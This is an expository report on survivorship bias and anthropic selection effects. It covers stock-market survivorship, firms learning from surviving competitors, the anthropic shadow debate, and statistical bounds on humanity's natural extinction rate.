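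For the buyer who has only histories, this correction removes all 5,060 unit-years of data, because she began observing each unit at age ten. If she then watches the 506 survivors for one more year, she can expect about 15 failures, from which she can estimate the 3% annual failure rate.

The remaining option is to model how failures drop out of the sample. Suppose the buyer can take units apart and finds that 54 of the survivors are fragile. If she also knows that a fragile unit has a 10.7% chance of lasting ten years, she can divide 54 by 0.107 and infer that the batch began with about 500 fragile units. This estimate depends heavily on the model. If she wrongly believed that the fragile units' hazard was 25% a year instead of 20%, she would infer about 960. The survivors' histories fit both values equally well, so she has to estimate the hazard from other data, such as a test that runs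 fragile units until they fail.

Vaupel and Yashin address a related problem, which is how to estimate the number of people a vaccine protected when it protects some fully and others hardly at all. They assume that earlier studies have established the hazards of the two groups. The researcher then finds the initial share of protected people that makes the observed data most likely. This method can estimate the sizes of the hidden groups, but it can't recover unrecorded deaths, because the data must include the age of everyone who died and the age at which observation of everyone else stopped.

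### Stock markets that stayed open

Financial economists have argued for thirty years about how much survivorship distorts estimates of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe short-term investments. In America, this premium has been about 6% a year over the past century. Standard economic models have trouble explaining why investors would demand so much extra for the risk, a problem known as the equity premium puzzle. Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995), in *Survival*, argue that studies of the premium implicitly select markets that survived. The samples leave out markets that closed, although an investor who had bought shares across the world in 1920 would have owned some of those too.

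*Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) explains a model in which a market's price follows a random walk with some average growth, and the market ceases to exist if the price ever touches a lower bound. Anyone who looks only at surviving markets will overestimate the average growth, and the overestimate is larger if the bound is higher.

An invented market illustrates how large the bias can be. The logarithm of its price has no tendency to rise or fall and typically moves by 20% a year, and the market closes for good if the price ever halves from its starting level. The standard formula for such a random walk gives a 69% chance that the market closes within 75 years. If it survives, its price will on average have grown by about 2% a year, entirely because of selection. If the market instead closes only after losing 90% of its starting price, the chance of closing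 falls to 18% and the spurious growth to 0.7% a year.

Li and Xu (2002) raise a similar objection in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*. They derive a general relationship between a market's chance of surviving and the average bias among survivors. A large bias requires a chance of failure that they consider unrealistically high, so they conclude that the bias in the American data is probably not significant.

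Data from other countries point to some distortion, but its size depends on the comparison. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected price indexes for 39 markets. From 1921 to 1996, American shares rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the most of any country, while the median for the others was 0.8%. That gap of 3.5 points overstates the distortion, because a median gives small markets the same weight as large ones. Goetzmann reports that a world index without the United States, weighted by the size of each economy, rose by 3.39% a year. That leaves a gap of less than one point, which he says is too small to explain the puzzle.

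The distortion is far larger for markets that closed and later reopened. Many "emerging" markets had traded for years before investors stopped following them, and databases often begin only when the markets most recently re-emerged. Goetzmann and Jorion found earlier data for 11 of these markets, whose returns averaged 1.3% a year before they emerged and 23.7% a year afterwards. Goetzmann allows that some of the difference may reflect real economic change, but he advises investors to check for such change before relying on the later figure.

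Van Binsbergen, Hua and Wachter (2020), in *Is The United States A Lucky Survivor*, use 55 countries to estimate how much of the American premium was luck. They define a crash as a year in which shares lose more than 30%, and they imagine an investor who learns about the American risk partly from crashes elsewhere. The investor treats each country's crash risk as a draw from a common distribution, which she estimates from all the countries together. In the simplest version of the model, her estimate for one country is

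(crashes in that country + α) / (years of data + α + β)

where α and β act like the crashes and crash-free years of an imaginary earlier record. Suppose the other countries' experience is worth 20 years with two crashes. A country with no crash in 23 years then gets an estimate of 2/43, or 4.7% a year, and one with no crash in 100 years gets 2/120, or 1.7%. On its own record alone, each would have a crash frequency of zero.

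Using a fuller model in which crashes also cluster across countries and over time, van Binsbergen and colleagues attribute about 2 of the 6 points to luck and to investors' gradual discovery that crashes were rarer than they had feared. The published version (van Binsbergen, Hua and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Finance*) also puts the share at about one third. This conflicts with Li and Xu less than it seems to, because the estimate covers milder bad luck, such as a 30% crash that a market can survive, than the closures in their argument. The estimate also assumes that the United States was similar enough to other countries for their crashes to be informative about its own risk.

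### Firms that copy surviving firms

Managers face a similar problem when they study other companies to learn what works. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Denrell argues that observable firms are the survivors of a much larger population, and that books and the business press narrow the sample further by focusing on successes. His main result is that a risky practice can seem to improve performance among surviving firms even if it has no effect on performance in the full population.

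Suppose 100 firms adopt a cautious practice and all break even. Another 100 adopt a risky one, and half gain 20% while the other half lose 20% and close. Both practices return zero on average. But a manager who looks only at the firms still in business sees a 20% return from the risky practice and nothing from the cautious one. The manager overestimates the risky practice's average return by 20 points here. In general, the size of the error depends on how widely results vary and how many of the losers disappear.

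Denrell finds that, among survivors, firms that concentrate their resources look better than firms that diversify, and unreliable, uninformed practices look better than reliable, informed ones. The buyer in the factory example underestimates a danger that all the units share to some degree. Managers who learn only from survivors can also misjudge which of two practices is better, and may choose the one more likely to ruin them.

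A list of closed firms would only partly fix this problem. Companies with unsuccessful strategies either go out of business or change their approach, according to an article on Denrell's work (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2004). If a firm tried the risky practice, lost money, dropped it and survived, a survey of current practices would count it as cautious. To compare the two practices fairly, a researcher needs to know which one each firm adopted at the start.

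## Does it matter that we could not have observed our own extinction?

A buyer who sees only surviving machines learns nothing about the hazard from their clean histories, because she would have seen survivors whatever the hazard was. People who study Earth's past seem to be in the same position. However often eruptions or impacts sterilise planets, geologists can only look back on a history in which Earth was not sterilised. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that estimates of the hazard based on this history are therefore systematically too low.

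### The argument for a shadow

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, which may have cut the human population to about 1,000 some 74,000 years ago. In a given stretch of the past, the catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Since we exist, either there was no catastrophe or our ancestors survived it. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

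PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues set P at 0.5 per million years and Q at 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive it on 50 of those. The other 500 would have no eruption, so 550 would still have people after a million years. Only 50 of those 550, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past, although the real chance of one was 1 in 2.

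The ratio between the two probabilities is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter. In this example it is 5.5, which they take to mean that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate. With Q at 0.01 the ratio would be 50.5, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They conclude that for events certain to extinguish humanity, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

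Whether a past catastrophe lies in the anthropic shadow depends on its severity and its date. A very large impact four billion years ago is compatible with our existence. But if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find its traces. According to Ćirković and colleagues, the absence of such traces therefore does not show that such impacts are improbable.

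The argument applies only to hazards whose estimated frequency comes largely from Earth's own record. Some other risks can be estimated without relying on Earth having survived. For example, astronomers can count supernovae in other galaxies, and they can estimate the risk from a passing black hole using what they know about the stars near the Sun.

### Jack and the supervolcano

Thomas tests the argument on a slightly more complex model. An eruption occurs before each generation of Earthlings with probability P, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He knows from the rocks that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far, and that life survived them all. Thomas claims that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f, without correcting for the fatal eruptions he could not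 have observed.

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she catches only fish longer than six inches and can learn nothing about smaller ones from her catch. Thomas then supposes that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that Sarah knows this. She still could not have caught a small fish, but the size of the holes is now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. So even when Sarah knows that she could not have made a different observation, she must also ask what she can learn from having this particular net.

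The same question distinguishes the David who sought out centenarians from the David who chose his subjects when they were young. Jack needs to ask what he can learn from the existence of an nth generation, since there would probably never have been one if eruptions were frequent and usually fatal.

### From a coin to a human being

To show that Jack is in the same position as someone flipping a coin, Thomas gets from one to the other in three steps.

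In Thomas's example, Jacob flips a coin many times and counts the heads to estimate its bias. A dog, Gemma, has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. Heads represent eruptions, and barks represent fatal ones. Suppose Jacob gets two heads in 20 flips, and Gemma has a 90% chance of barking at each. The chance that she stays silent through both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, whether the coin lands heads 10% of the time or 50%. Once Jacob has counted the heads, he therefore learns nothing more about the coin from her silence.

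Jill belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where she studies Earth's eruptions and faces no risk of extinction. Her evidence is like Jacob's, except that a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever live. Thomas thinks this difference should not affect her estimate, though it can matter on other views about self-locating belief.

The last step of the argument goes from Jill to Jack. Suppose they pool everything they know about the eruptions and about each other. Their knowledge then differs only in that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill". This could change Jack's estimate only if being Jack were more probable on some values of P than on others. But whatever P is, their shared evidence leaves each of them with the same two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill, and Thomas argues that these are equally likely. If Jack corrected for the shadow anyway, he and Jill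 could look at the same rock samples and give probabilities for the next eruption that differ several-fold.

### Where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong

The arithmetic behind the 5.5 is correct. If Jack knew that P was 1/2 and Q was 1/10, and that life had survived, he should expect to find eruptions before about 1 in 11 generations. But this doesn't settle his question, which is whether finding eruptions at that rate suggests that P is 1/2.

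Suppose Jack belongs to the eleventh generation and has found one eruption. Q is 1/10, and he considers only two values of P.

| | If P = 1/2 | If P = 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that life survives all 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

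The second row gives the shadow argument. Among survivors, one eruption in 11 generations is typical of planets where P is 1/2, so this row alone suggests that the record understates the danger. But life rarely survives on such planets, and the first row accounts for this. Together, the two rows favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that lands heads once in 11 flips.

Thomas calls the mistake of using only the second row base-rate neglect. He compares the case to a medical test that rarely comes back negative for people who have a disease. A negative result is then strong evidence of health, but a patient who was very likely to be ill may still be ill. Suppose the test misses 1% of sick people and healthy people always test negative. A doctor who was 99.9% sure that her patient was ill should still be about 91% sure after a negative result. Jack's survival matters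 in the same way as the doctor's earlier confidence, because it should have made him think that P is low before he looks at any rocks.

The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* leads to the same result. It covers N occasions on which a disaster could happen, each with probability α, and each disaster is lethal with probability β. The probability that an observer exists and finds k disasters in the past is proportional to

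α^k × (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k

The last factor doesn't contain α, so it doesn't affect the estimate of how often disasters happen. With the uniform prior that Ćirković and colleagues use, the most probable value of α is k/N, the observed frequency.

Crisford (2022) had earlier made much the same objection in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which imagines catastrophes that kill nobody but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. If the sky is still blue after a million years, there have probably been fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest. But once the inhabitants have counted the catastrophes, they should ignore the colour of the sky when they estimate the rate. A blue sky makes their record less typical, but it is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two effects cancel exactly.

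This can be hard to believe because simulations seem to show the bias directly. The online post *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy* argues for the shadow with a simulation of 100,000 worlds that disasters can wipe out. Suppose P is 1/2 on half of 100,000 planets and 1/11 on the other half, with Q at 1/10 as before. After 11 generations, about 70 of the dangerous planets and 19,550 of the safer ones still have life. Survivors on the dangerous planets have indeed seen fewer eruptions than P would predict. But a survivor who has seen exactly one eruption doesn't know which kind of planet she is on. About 1,955 planets have survivors who have seen exactly one, and all but 27 of those planets are safer ones.

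When every eruption is fatal, Jack can be sure without checking that there were none. Thomas says he should then believe that P is close to zero, just as someone who has seen a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row should believe that its chance of landing heads is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low in either case. In October 2024, in an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell identified this underestimation as the sound part of the shadow argument. Someone who has never seen rain, and so gives it a probability of zero, is also underestimating. Both estimates can be corrected by starting from a prior and lowering it as more time passes without the event.

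### Can a survivor treat survival as guaranteed?

The shadow argument fails unless its defenders have a reason to leave out the first row of the table. Crisford considers the most obvious reason, that nobody can observe their own non-existence, so nobody should treat their existence as evidence.

He tests this idea with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, points it at herself, pulls the trigger and survives. If she learned nothing from surviving, she would still think she was equally likely to be holding either gun, and she would swap guns for a small bribe before a second round. A player who always swaps has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving both rounds, because she has to fire the dangerous gun once, while a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance.

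Jonas Moss, a commenter on the essay, had argued that the survivor learns nothing. He called this the worm's-eye view, in which an observer counts only the outcomes she could live to see. He abandoned it after this exchange because it requires her to treat survival as certain when she learns about the gun but uncertain when she decides whether to fire it again.

Will Howard used a game to raise a similar objection to Thomas. A player repeatedly draws a ball from a jar and puts it back, and drawing a red ball kills her. After some number of rounds, she must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. Everyone who gets to choose has seen only green balls. Howard argued that if they update on this, they will always draw again, however dangerous the jar is.

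Suppose 500 players have jars with 20% red balls, another 500 have jars with 5%, and no player knows which kind they have. After ten rounds, about 54 players in the first group and 299 in the second are alive. A survivor who updates on her survival estimates the risk of another draw at 7.3%, so she draws. If all 353 survivors do this, about 26 die. A survivor who thinks she has learned nothing estimates the risk at 12.5%, so she takes the fixed 10% risk instead. If all of them do this, about 35 die. Players who agreed on a rule before the first round to keep as many of them alive as possible would therefore agree to count survival as evidence. That rule wouldn't always lead them to draw again. After only two rounds, the updated risk is about 11%, so they should take the fixed 10% risk.

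Howard withdrew the objection after simulating his own game. The players who reach the choice are a selected group, as he had said, but players with safer jars are more likely to reach it, and Bayes's theorem already accounts for this.

### Self-locating belief

The step from Jacob to Jill is more open to dispute, because fatal eruptions affect how many people ever live. Thomas illustrates why this could matter with a man who knows that the world contains either 10 people or 100, but not which of them he is. Learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by about ten to one, since he was more likely to be Jacob among 10 people than among 100. A belief about who or when one is, such as "I am Jacob" or "this is the second century", is called a self-locating belief. If such beliefs are evidence about the number of people, they might also be evidence about eruptions.

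Philosophers have two main rules for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption, a person reasons as if she were drawn at random from all the observers who ever exist in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. Under the self-indication assumption, she also treats her existence as evidence for worlds with more observers, in proportion to their number.

Trammell works out what each rule implies in a small example. A world lasts for one period or two, with one observer in each period. The chance that a catastrophe ends the world after the first period is either 1/2 or 1/10, and each value has a prior probability of 1/2. The question is what probability an observer who finds herself in the second period should give to the higher value.

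Under self-sampling, she first asks how likely she was to find herself in the second period. If the hazard is 1/2, the world has a 1/2 chance of reaching that period, and she then has a 1/2 chance of being the second observer and not the first, which makes 1/4. If the hazard is 1/10, the figure is 9/10 × 1/2, or 9/20. With equal priors, the probability of the higher hazard is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 9/20) = 5/14, or about 0.36

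Under self-indication, she begins by favouring worlds with more observers. The higher hazard gives 1.5 observers on average and the lower one 1.9, so her starting probability for the higher hazard is 1.5/3.4, or 15/34. On average, one third of the observers under the higher hazard are in the second period, compared with 9/19 under the lower one. The result is

(15/34 × 1/3) / (15/34 × 1/3 + 19/34 × 9/19) = 5/14

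She would get the same answer by ignoring the fact that she could not have observed extinction and updating on survival as in this report's first table. If survival were uninformative, as the shadow argument implies for events that are certain to be fatal, the answer would have stayed at 1/2.

The two rules can still disagree in other cases. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Trammell, adds a second planet with the same hazard as the first. An observer in the second period on one planet doesn't know whether the other planet survived. Finnveden finds that this observer should give the higher hazard a probability of about 0.385 under self-sampling and 0.357 under self-indication. The results differ because a low hazard makes the other planet more likely to have survivors too. There are then more observers, so under self-sampling she was less likely to be this particular one, which partly offsets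 the evidence for a low hazard from her own planet's survival.

Adding planets widens the gap, but only up to a point. With a very large number of planets, the same calculation gives about 0.41 under self-sampling, well below 1/2. Finnveden adds that the gap disappears if each planet's hazard is determined independently, and becomes very small if the reference class includes a large population whose size doesn't depend on the catastrophes.

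Trammell accepts the figures but doesn't think they show an anthropic shadow. He traces the gap to the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's future is probably short, because in a long one we would be unusually early among all the humans who ever live. Under self-sampling, this argument makes an observer pessimistic before she has survived anything. In the two-planet case, she assigns the higher hazard a probability of about 0.57 in the first period, compared with 0.5 under self-indication. By the second period, her probability has fallen to 0.385. Her odds on the higher hazard have fallen by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.8 under self-indication, so she learns more from surviving.

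Finnveden notes that if Jack and Jill use the same reference class, and it treats them alike, then any change that self-sampling makes to Jack's estimate also applies to Jill's. Such a change comes from the number of observers in the world, not from Jack's inability to observe his own extinction.

Thomas prefers not to rest his argument on either rule. He thinks that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to known chances, so that someone who knows a coin lands heads 40% of the time expects heads with probability 40%. He is much less interested in what people should believe when they have no idea who or when they are. Otherwise, he says, ordinary reasoning about a coin would depend on how many people the flip causes to exist. He expects this to be one of the controversial parts of his argument.

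### The reference class that a large shadow needs

A large shadow requires a narrower reference class. Suppose very many inhabited planets face the same hazard, and the observer counts herself as a sample only from people who live at the same stage of their planet's history as she does. With so many planets, some will reach that stage whatever the hazard, and everyone in her class lives on one of them. Like the buyer who sees only surviving machines, she was certain to find that her planet had survived, so its survival leaves the probability of the higher hazard at 1/2.

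Crisford had already found that the shadow argument works under these conditions, but he thinks the choice of reference class is arbitrary. In a model with numbered periods, it is clear who lives at the same stage. For real planets, the class might contain observers 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began on it, or 100,000 years after its first language, and there is no obvious reason to choose one of these over the others. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom rejects the doomsday argument because it depends too heavily on the choice of reference class, and Crisford thinks the anthropic shadow argument has the same flaw.

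Trammell knows of nobody who has argued for a reference class based directly on time, and Finnveden points out that *Anthropic Shadow* never mentions reference classes. The closest thing to a defence is *A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin and two anonymous coauthors, 2022), which restricts the class to people able to think about the anthropic shadow, on the grounds that an observer should count herself as a sample only from those asking the same question. This excludes hunter-gatherers and medieval writers, and makes the class on Earth only about 50 years old.

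If many planets produce such thinkers, and only at a late stage, this class would give a large shadow for geological hazards under self-sampling. Accepting this result requires believing that there are many such planets, preferring self-sampling to self-indication, and agreeing that someone who has never heard of the anthropic shadow is irrelevant to one's own chances. Turchin gives a reason for the last assumption, but this argument is very different from the original claim that counting past disasters underestimates the risk.

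### Lucky survivors and fragile worlds

Turchin also defends the shadow with an argument that depends less on reference classes. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core whose explosion would destroy the surface. Suppose such reactors explode at random, and every 100 million years they end life on half of the Earth-like planets that still have it. Life on a given planet then has about a 1 in 35 trillion chance of lasting 4.5 billion years. Planets where it did last that long would still face the same danger.

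On Thomas's view, survivors should doubt that the danger was ever that great. Someone might initially give only a one in a million chance to a half-life of a billion years, and the rest to a half-life of 100 million years. A planet with the longer half-life has about a 4% chance of surviving 4.5 billion years. After updating on the planet's survival, they would consider the longer half-life more than a million times as probable as the shorter one.

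Turchin accepts that this reasoning rules out extreme shadows, but he offers three replies in defense of milder ones. First, some dangers may come with habitability. Impacts probably created the Moon and may have brought water to Earth, so perhaps every planet that can produce observers is also exposed to large asteroids. If so, there would be no safer group of planets for survivors to come from.

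He also argues that dangerous planets may be more common than safe ones. If 10,000 planets each have a 1% chance of surviving and 10 planets are certain to survive, about 100 dangerous planets and all 10 safe ones survive. A survivor is then still about ten times as likely to be on a dangerous planet as on a safe one.

Finally, he suggests that the conditions that make life common may also endanger it. In a universe where life can spread from star to star, far more planets would be inhabited, but the stars would be closer together and asteroid impacts more frequent. Most observers might then live in dangerous surroundings.

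None of these replies depends on an anthropic shadow. In the example with 10,000 dangerous planets, they outnumbered safe ones by 1,000 to 1 at the start and by only 10 to 1 among the survivors. Survival is therefore evidence of safety by a factor of 100, but that is too weak to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 in favor of danger. If every habitable planet is exposed to large asteroids, safer planets have a prior of zero, which no evidence can change. If life is most common where catastrophes are frequent, a dangerous setting is probable because so many inhabited planets are there, whether or not their inhabitants could have observed their own extinction. Jill would reach the same conclusions about Earth if she had the same priors. To justify those priors, we would need to know how planets form and how common the dangerous ones are, which we cannot learn from Earth's own history.

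Turchin's main concern is what he calls anthropic fragility. He compares the world to an overinflated balloon, which has held so far but will burst at the touch of a pin. A world is fragile in this sense only if a catastrophe is long overdue and depends on some quantity that builds up slowly towards a threshold. People must also be changing that quantity in an unprecedented way, without knowing where the threshold is. Asteroid impacts don't qualify, since human activity barely raises the chance of a large one. Turchin's leading candidate is the climate. He suggests that it may have stayed habitable partly by chance, and that fairly small human emissions could push it into a "moist greenhouse" state with an average temperature of about 65°C.

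A danger that depends on a threshold does behave differently from one that strikes at random. Suppose a balloon will burst at some pressure between 0 and 100 units, with every value equally likely. If it has reached 60 without bursting, the threshold must lie between 60 and 100, so raising the pressure to 64 has a 10% chance of bursting it. Before anyone began to inflate it, the chance that it would burst between 60 and 64 was only 4%. If explosions instead happened purely at random, surviving for a long time would not make the planet any more delicate.

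Someone inside the balloon and someone across the street should both arrive at 10%, because the estimate doesn't depend on who is watching. Anthropic fragility is therefore a case of the problem of change, in which people push a system beyond the conditions under which it survived. That problem is serious whether or not there is an anthropic shadow. But it arises only if the climate, or some other system, has a threshold that people could push it past, and Turchin's argument from survival doesn't show that it does. Climate scientists would have to work that out from the physics, as would Jill on Mars.

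## What does humanity's survival so far say about natural extinction risk?

Humans have lived with asteroids, eruptions and epidemics for at least 200,000 years without dying out. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses that record to work out how large the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes could be. The record covers all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has thought of. Adding up the chances that each known hazard kills everybody would leave those out, and would rely on very uncertain estimates.

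### Bounds from the length of the record

The model assumes a constant extinction rate μ, which fits the fossil record of many groups of species fairly well. The chance that a species lasts at least t years is then e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each rate with a baseline of one in 100 million a year, under which humanity would almost certainly have survived until now. A rate has a relative likelihood of one in ten if it makes our survival a tenth as probable as the baseline does. For a record of 200,000 years, that rate is

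μ = ln(10) / 200,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 87,000 a year

For a relative likelihood of one in a million, ln(10) becomes ln(1,000,000), and the rate is about 1 in 14,000 a year. The bounds tighten if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate at a relative likelihood of 1 in 10 | Yearly rate at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
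| Fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

This is the rule of three with a constant of 2.3 instead of 3, because survival is nearly certain under the baseline and a relative likelihood of one in ten therefore corresponds to 90% confidence. As before, the result is not a probability for the rate itself, which would also depend on the prior.

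The 200,000-year figure is probably too low, since the oldest known fossil of a species is unlikely to come from its first members. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, allow for gaps in the fossil record and date the origin of *Homo sapiens* to about 320,000 or 330,000 years ago.

The two-million-year record is for the genus *Homo*, which survived because one of its species did. Six of the seven *Homo* species in van Holstein and Foley's data are extinct. The record therefore bounds the rate at which the whole genus would die out, but a single species could face a higher rate.

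### How long it takes to become an observer

A species must be able to date fossils to estimate how long it has survived. If that ability takes 200,000 years to develop, every species that makes the estimate will find that it has survived at least that long, however dangerous its surroundings. This selection effect also underlies the anthropic shadow. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much it could distort their bounds. They call the ability "observerhood" and recalculate the likelihood given that the species reached it before going extinct, using four models of how long that takes.

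| How observerhood arises | What this might represent | Effect on the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| One random step with a constant yearly chance | A mutation that makes language possible | Less than a factor of 2 |
| One random step that becomes more likely with time | Growing populations that speed up cultural change | Larger if the chance rises steeply |
| Several random steps in sequence | Gradual development of tools, culture and language | Larger if there are many steps |
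| A fixed time, the same for every species | Steady accumulation of traits | Can remove all the information |

In the simplest model, the step has the same chance θ of happening each year, and the adjusted likelihood is

L* = (1 + μ/θ) e^(−μt) − (μ/θ) e^(−(μ+θ)t)

If the step comes quickly, this is almost the same as e^(−μt), and the original bounds hold. As θ approaches zero, it becomes (1 + μt) e^(−μt). μt must then be 3.89 instead of 2.30 for the result to equal one in ten, so the bound loosens from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000 a year. The stricter bound loosens only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000. Making the step even rarer does not loosen either bound further.

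The effect has a limit. Suppose a species typically lasts only 1,000 years, while the step to observerhood takes a million years on average. Only about one species in 1,000 takes the step before it dies out. Those few take it after about 1,000 years on average, because a species that needed much longer would almost certainly have gone extinct first. Their observers therefore look back on a short history. Observers who look back on 200,000 years are very unlikely to belong to such a short-lived species.

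If a species always takes τ years to develop observers, none can do so early, which removes this possibility. The adjusted likelihood is then e^(−μ(t−τ)), which counts only the years after the first τ. With τ at 190,000, humanity has 10,000 informative years, and the upper bound on the extinction rate at a relative likelihood of one in ten rises to 1 in 4,300 a year. With τ at 200,000, the likelihood is 1 for every rate, so the record gives no information about the rate.

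Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this model implausible because biological and cultural change always involve some chance. If the extinction rate were 1 in 10,000 a year and the fixed requirement were 200,000 years, humanity's chance of lasting long enough would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million. They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck in surviving should also allow for some luck in developing early, unless early observers are even less likely than that. They print the chance as 1 in 200 million, possibly a slip in converting 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the correct figure makes their argument slightly stronger.

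The same objection applies to models that are nearly fixed. The second model can combine an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 with a typical record of about 200,000 years only if the yearly chance of the step grows with the thirteenth power of time, so that each doubling of a species's age multiplies the chance by about 8,000. Of the species that become observers before dying out, only about 1% do so within 100,000 years, and fewer than one in a trillion within 10,000.

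Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite the uneven spread of art and advanced tools as evidence that the timing can vary. These became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This is some evidence against a rigid timetable, but it doesn't show that observers could have appeared within 10,000 years. Even the earliest examples come tens of thousands of years after the first modern humans, and people who made art were still far from being able to date fossils.

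### Putting the missing evidence back

Thomas thinks the original bounds need no correction in any of the four models. The adjusted likelihood takes it as given that humanity became an observer before going extinct, and asks what its age adds. But reaching that point was itself improbable if the extinction rate is high, so it is part of the evidence. We also know more than the adjusted likelihood uses, namely that humanity has already become an observer and is still here. If T is the lifespan of the species and S the time it takes to become an observer, the likelihood of all this is

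P(T ≥ t ≥ S | μ) = P(S ≤ t | T ≥ t) × e^(−μt)

The first factor is the chance that a species which has lasted t years has become an observer by then. It doesn't depend on the extinction rate μ, so it drops out when we compare rates. This leaves the uncorrected likelihood, so the original bounds don't change.

In the fixed-time example, e^(−20) is the likelihood that the adjustment removes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use this number to argue that the model is implausible. Thomas treats it as direct evidence against an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, even if the model is right. The adjustment makes the same mistake as leaving out the first row of the table about Jack and the supervolcano.

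The cancellation requires that the time to observerhood doesn't depend on the extinction rate. Both sides assume this for natural hazards, but it could be false. For example, if the climatic upheavals that threaten a species also speed up its cultural development, the first factor would vary with μ.

This disagreement makes little practical difference. Someone who rejects Thomas's argument, perhaps because she prefers a narrow reference class, still gets a bound of about 1 in 51,000 if becoming an observer takes a single random step. Humanity's survival loses most of its value as evidence for her only if early observers are almost impossible.

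### The date of Earth's formation

Tegmark and Bostrom consider larger catastrophes, which would destroy or permanently sterilise a whole planet. They reject Earth's survival as evidence about these catastrophes, so they look for evidence that doesn't depend on it.

For some catastrophes, other planets can provide evidence that does not depend on Earth's survival. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years, although life on Earth could have survived if one had. This evidence is weaker if such a collapse would have released particles that destroyed Earth, because no one would be here to observe it. Planets that astronomers have seen passing in front of other stars, and stars more than 10 billion years old, reduce this problem.

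Looking at other planets can't tell us how common vacuum decay is. In this hypothetical event, space itself drops to a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, so nobody could see it destroy another planet before it arrived here. Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of Earth's formation instead. If regions of space are often destroyed, most observers will live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough for observers to appear on planets that formed late. Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such destruction is rare.

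The bound depends on the rate at which habitable planets formed at each time, which comes from a published simulation. If τ is the average time before a catastrophe strikes a given region, the region's chance of lasting until time t is e^(−t/τ). Multiplying the formation rate by this factor and rescaling gives the distribution of formation dates that observers would find. The calculation doesn't require knowing how long observers take to evolve. A planet that forms at time t_p and needs a further t_o to produce observers has a survival chance of e^(−(t_p+t_o)/τ), which is the product of e^(−t_p/τ) and e^(−t_o/τ). The second factor is the same whatever the formation date, so it cancels in the rescaling.

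If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would find that their planet formed as late as Earth did. Shorter timescales make a late date rarer still, so Tegmark and Bostrom rule them out with 95% confidence. They expect errors in the simulation and other assumptions to change the figures somewhat, but not the conclusion that such catastrophes are extremely rare. (They go on to derive a limit on the danger from particle colliders, which also requires an argument from physics.)

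Thomas objects that this calculation, too, takes the existence of observers for granted and uses only the date. The full evidence is that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, that Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and that observers appeared roughly 4.5 billion years after that. Only the absence of decay has a probability that depends on τ, so the likelihood is e^(−13.7/τ) times a constant. Setting e^(−13.7/τ) to 0.05 gives τ = 4.57 billion years, which Thomas reports as 4.5 billion. The same formula gives the other two values in the last column.

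| Confidence | Lower bound on τ from Earth's formation date | Lower bound on τ from survival since the Big Bang |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 billion years | 4.6 billion years |
| 99% | 1.6 billion years | 3.0 billion years |
| 99.9% | 1.1 billion years | 2.0 billion years |

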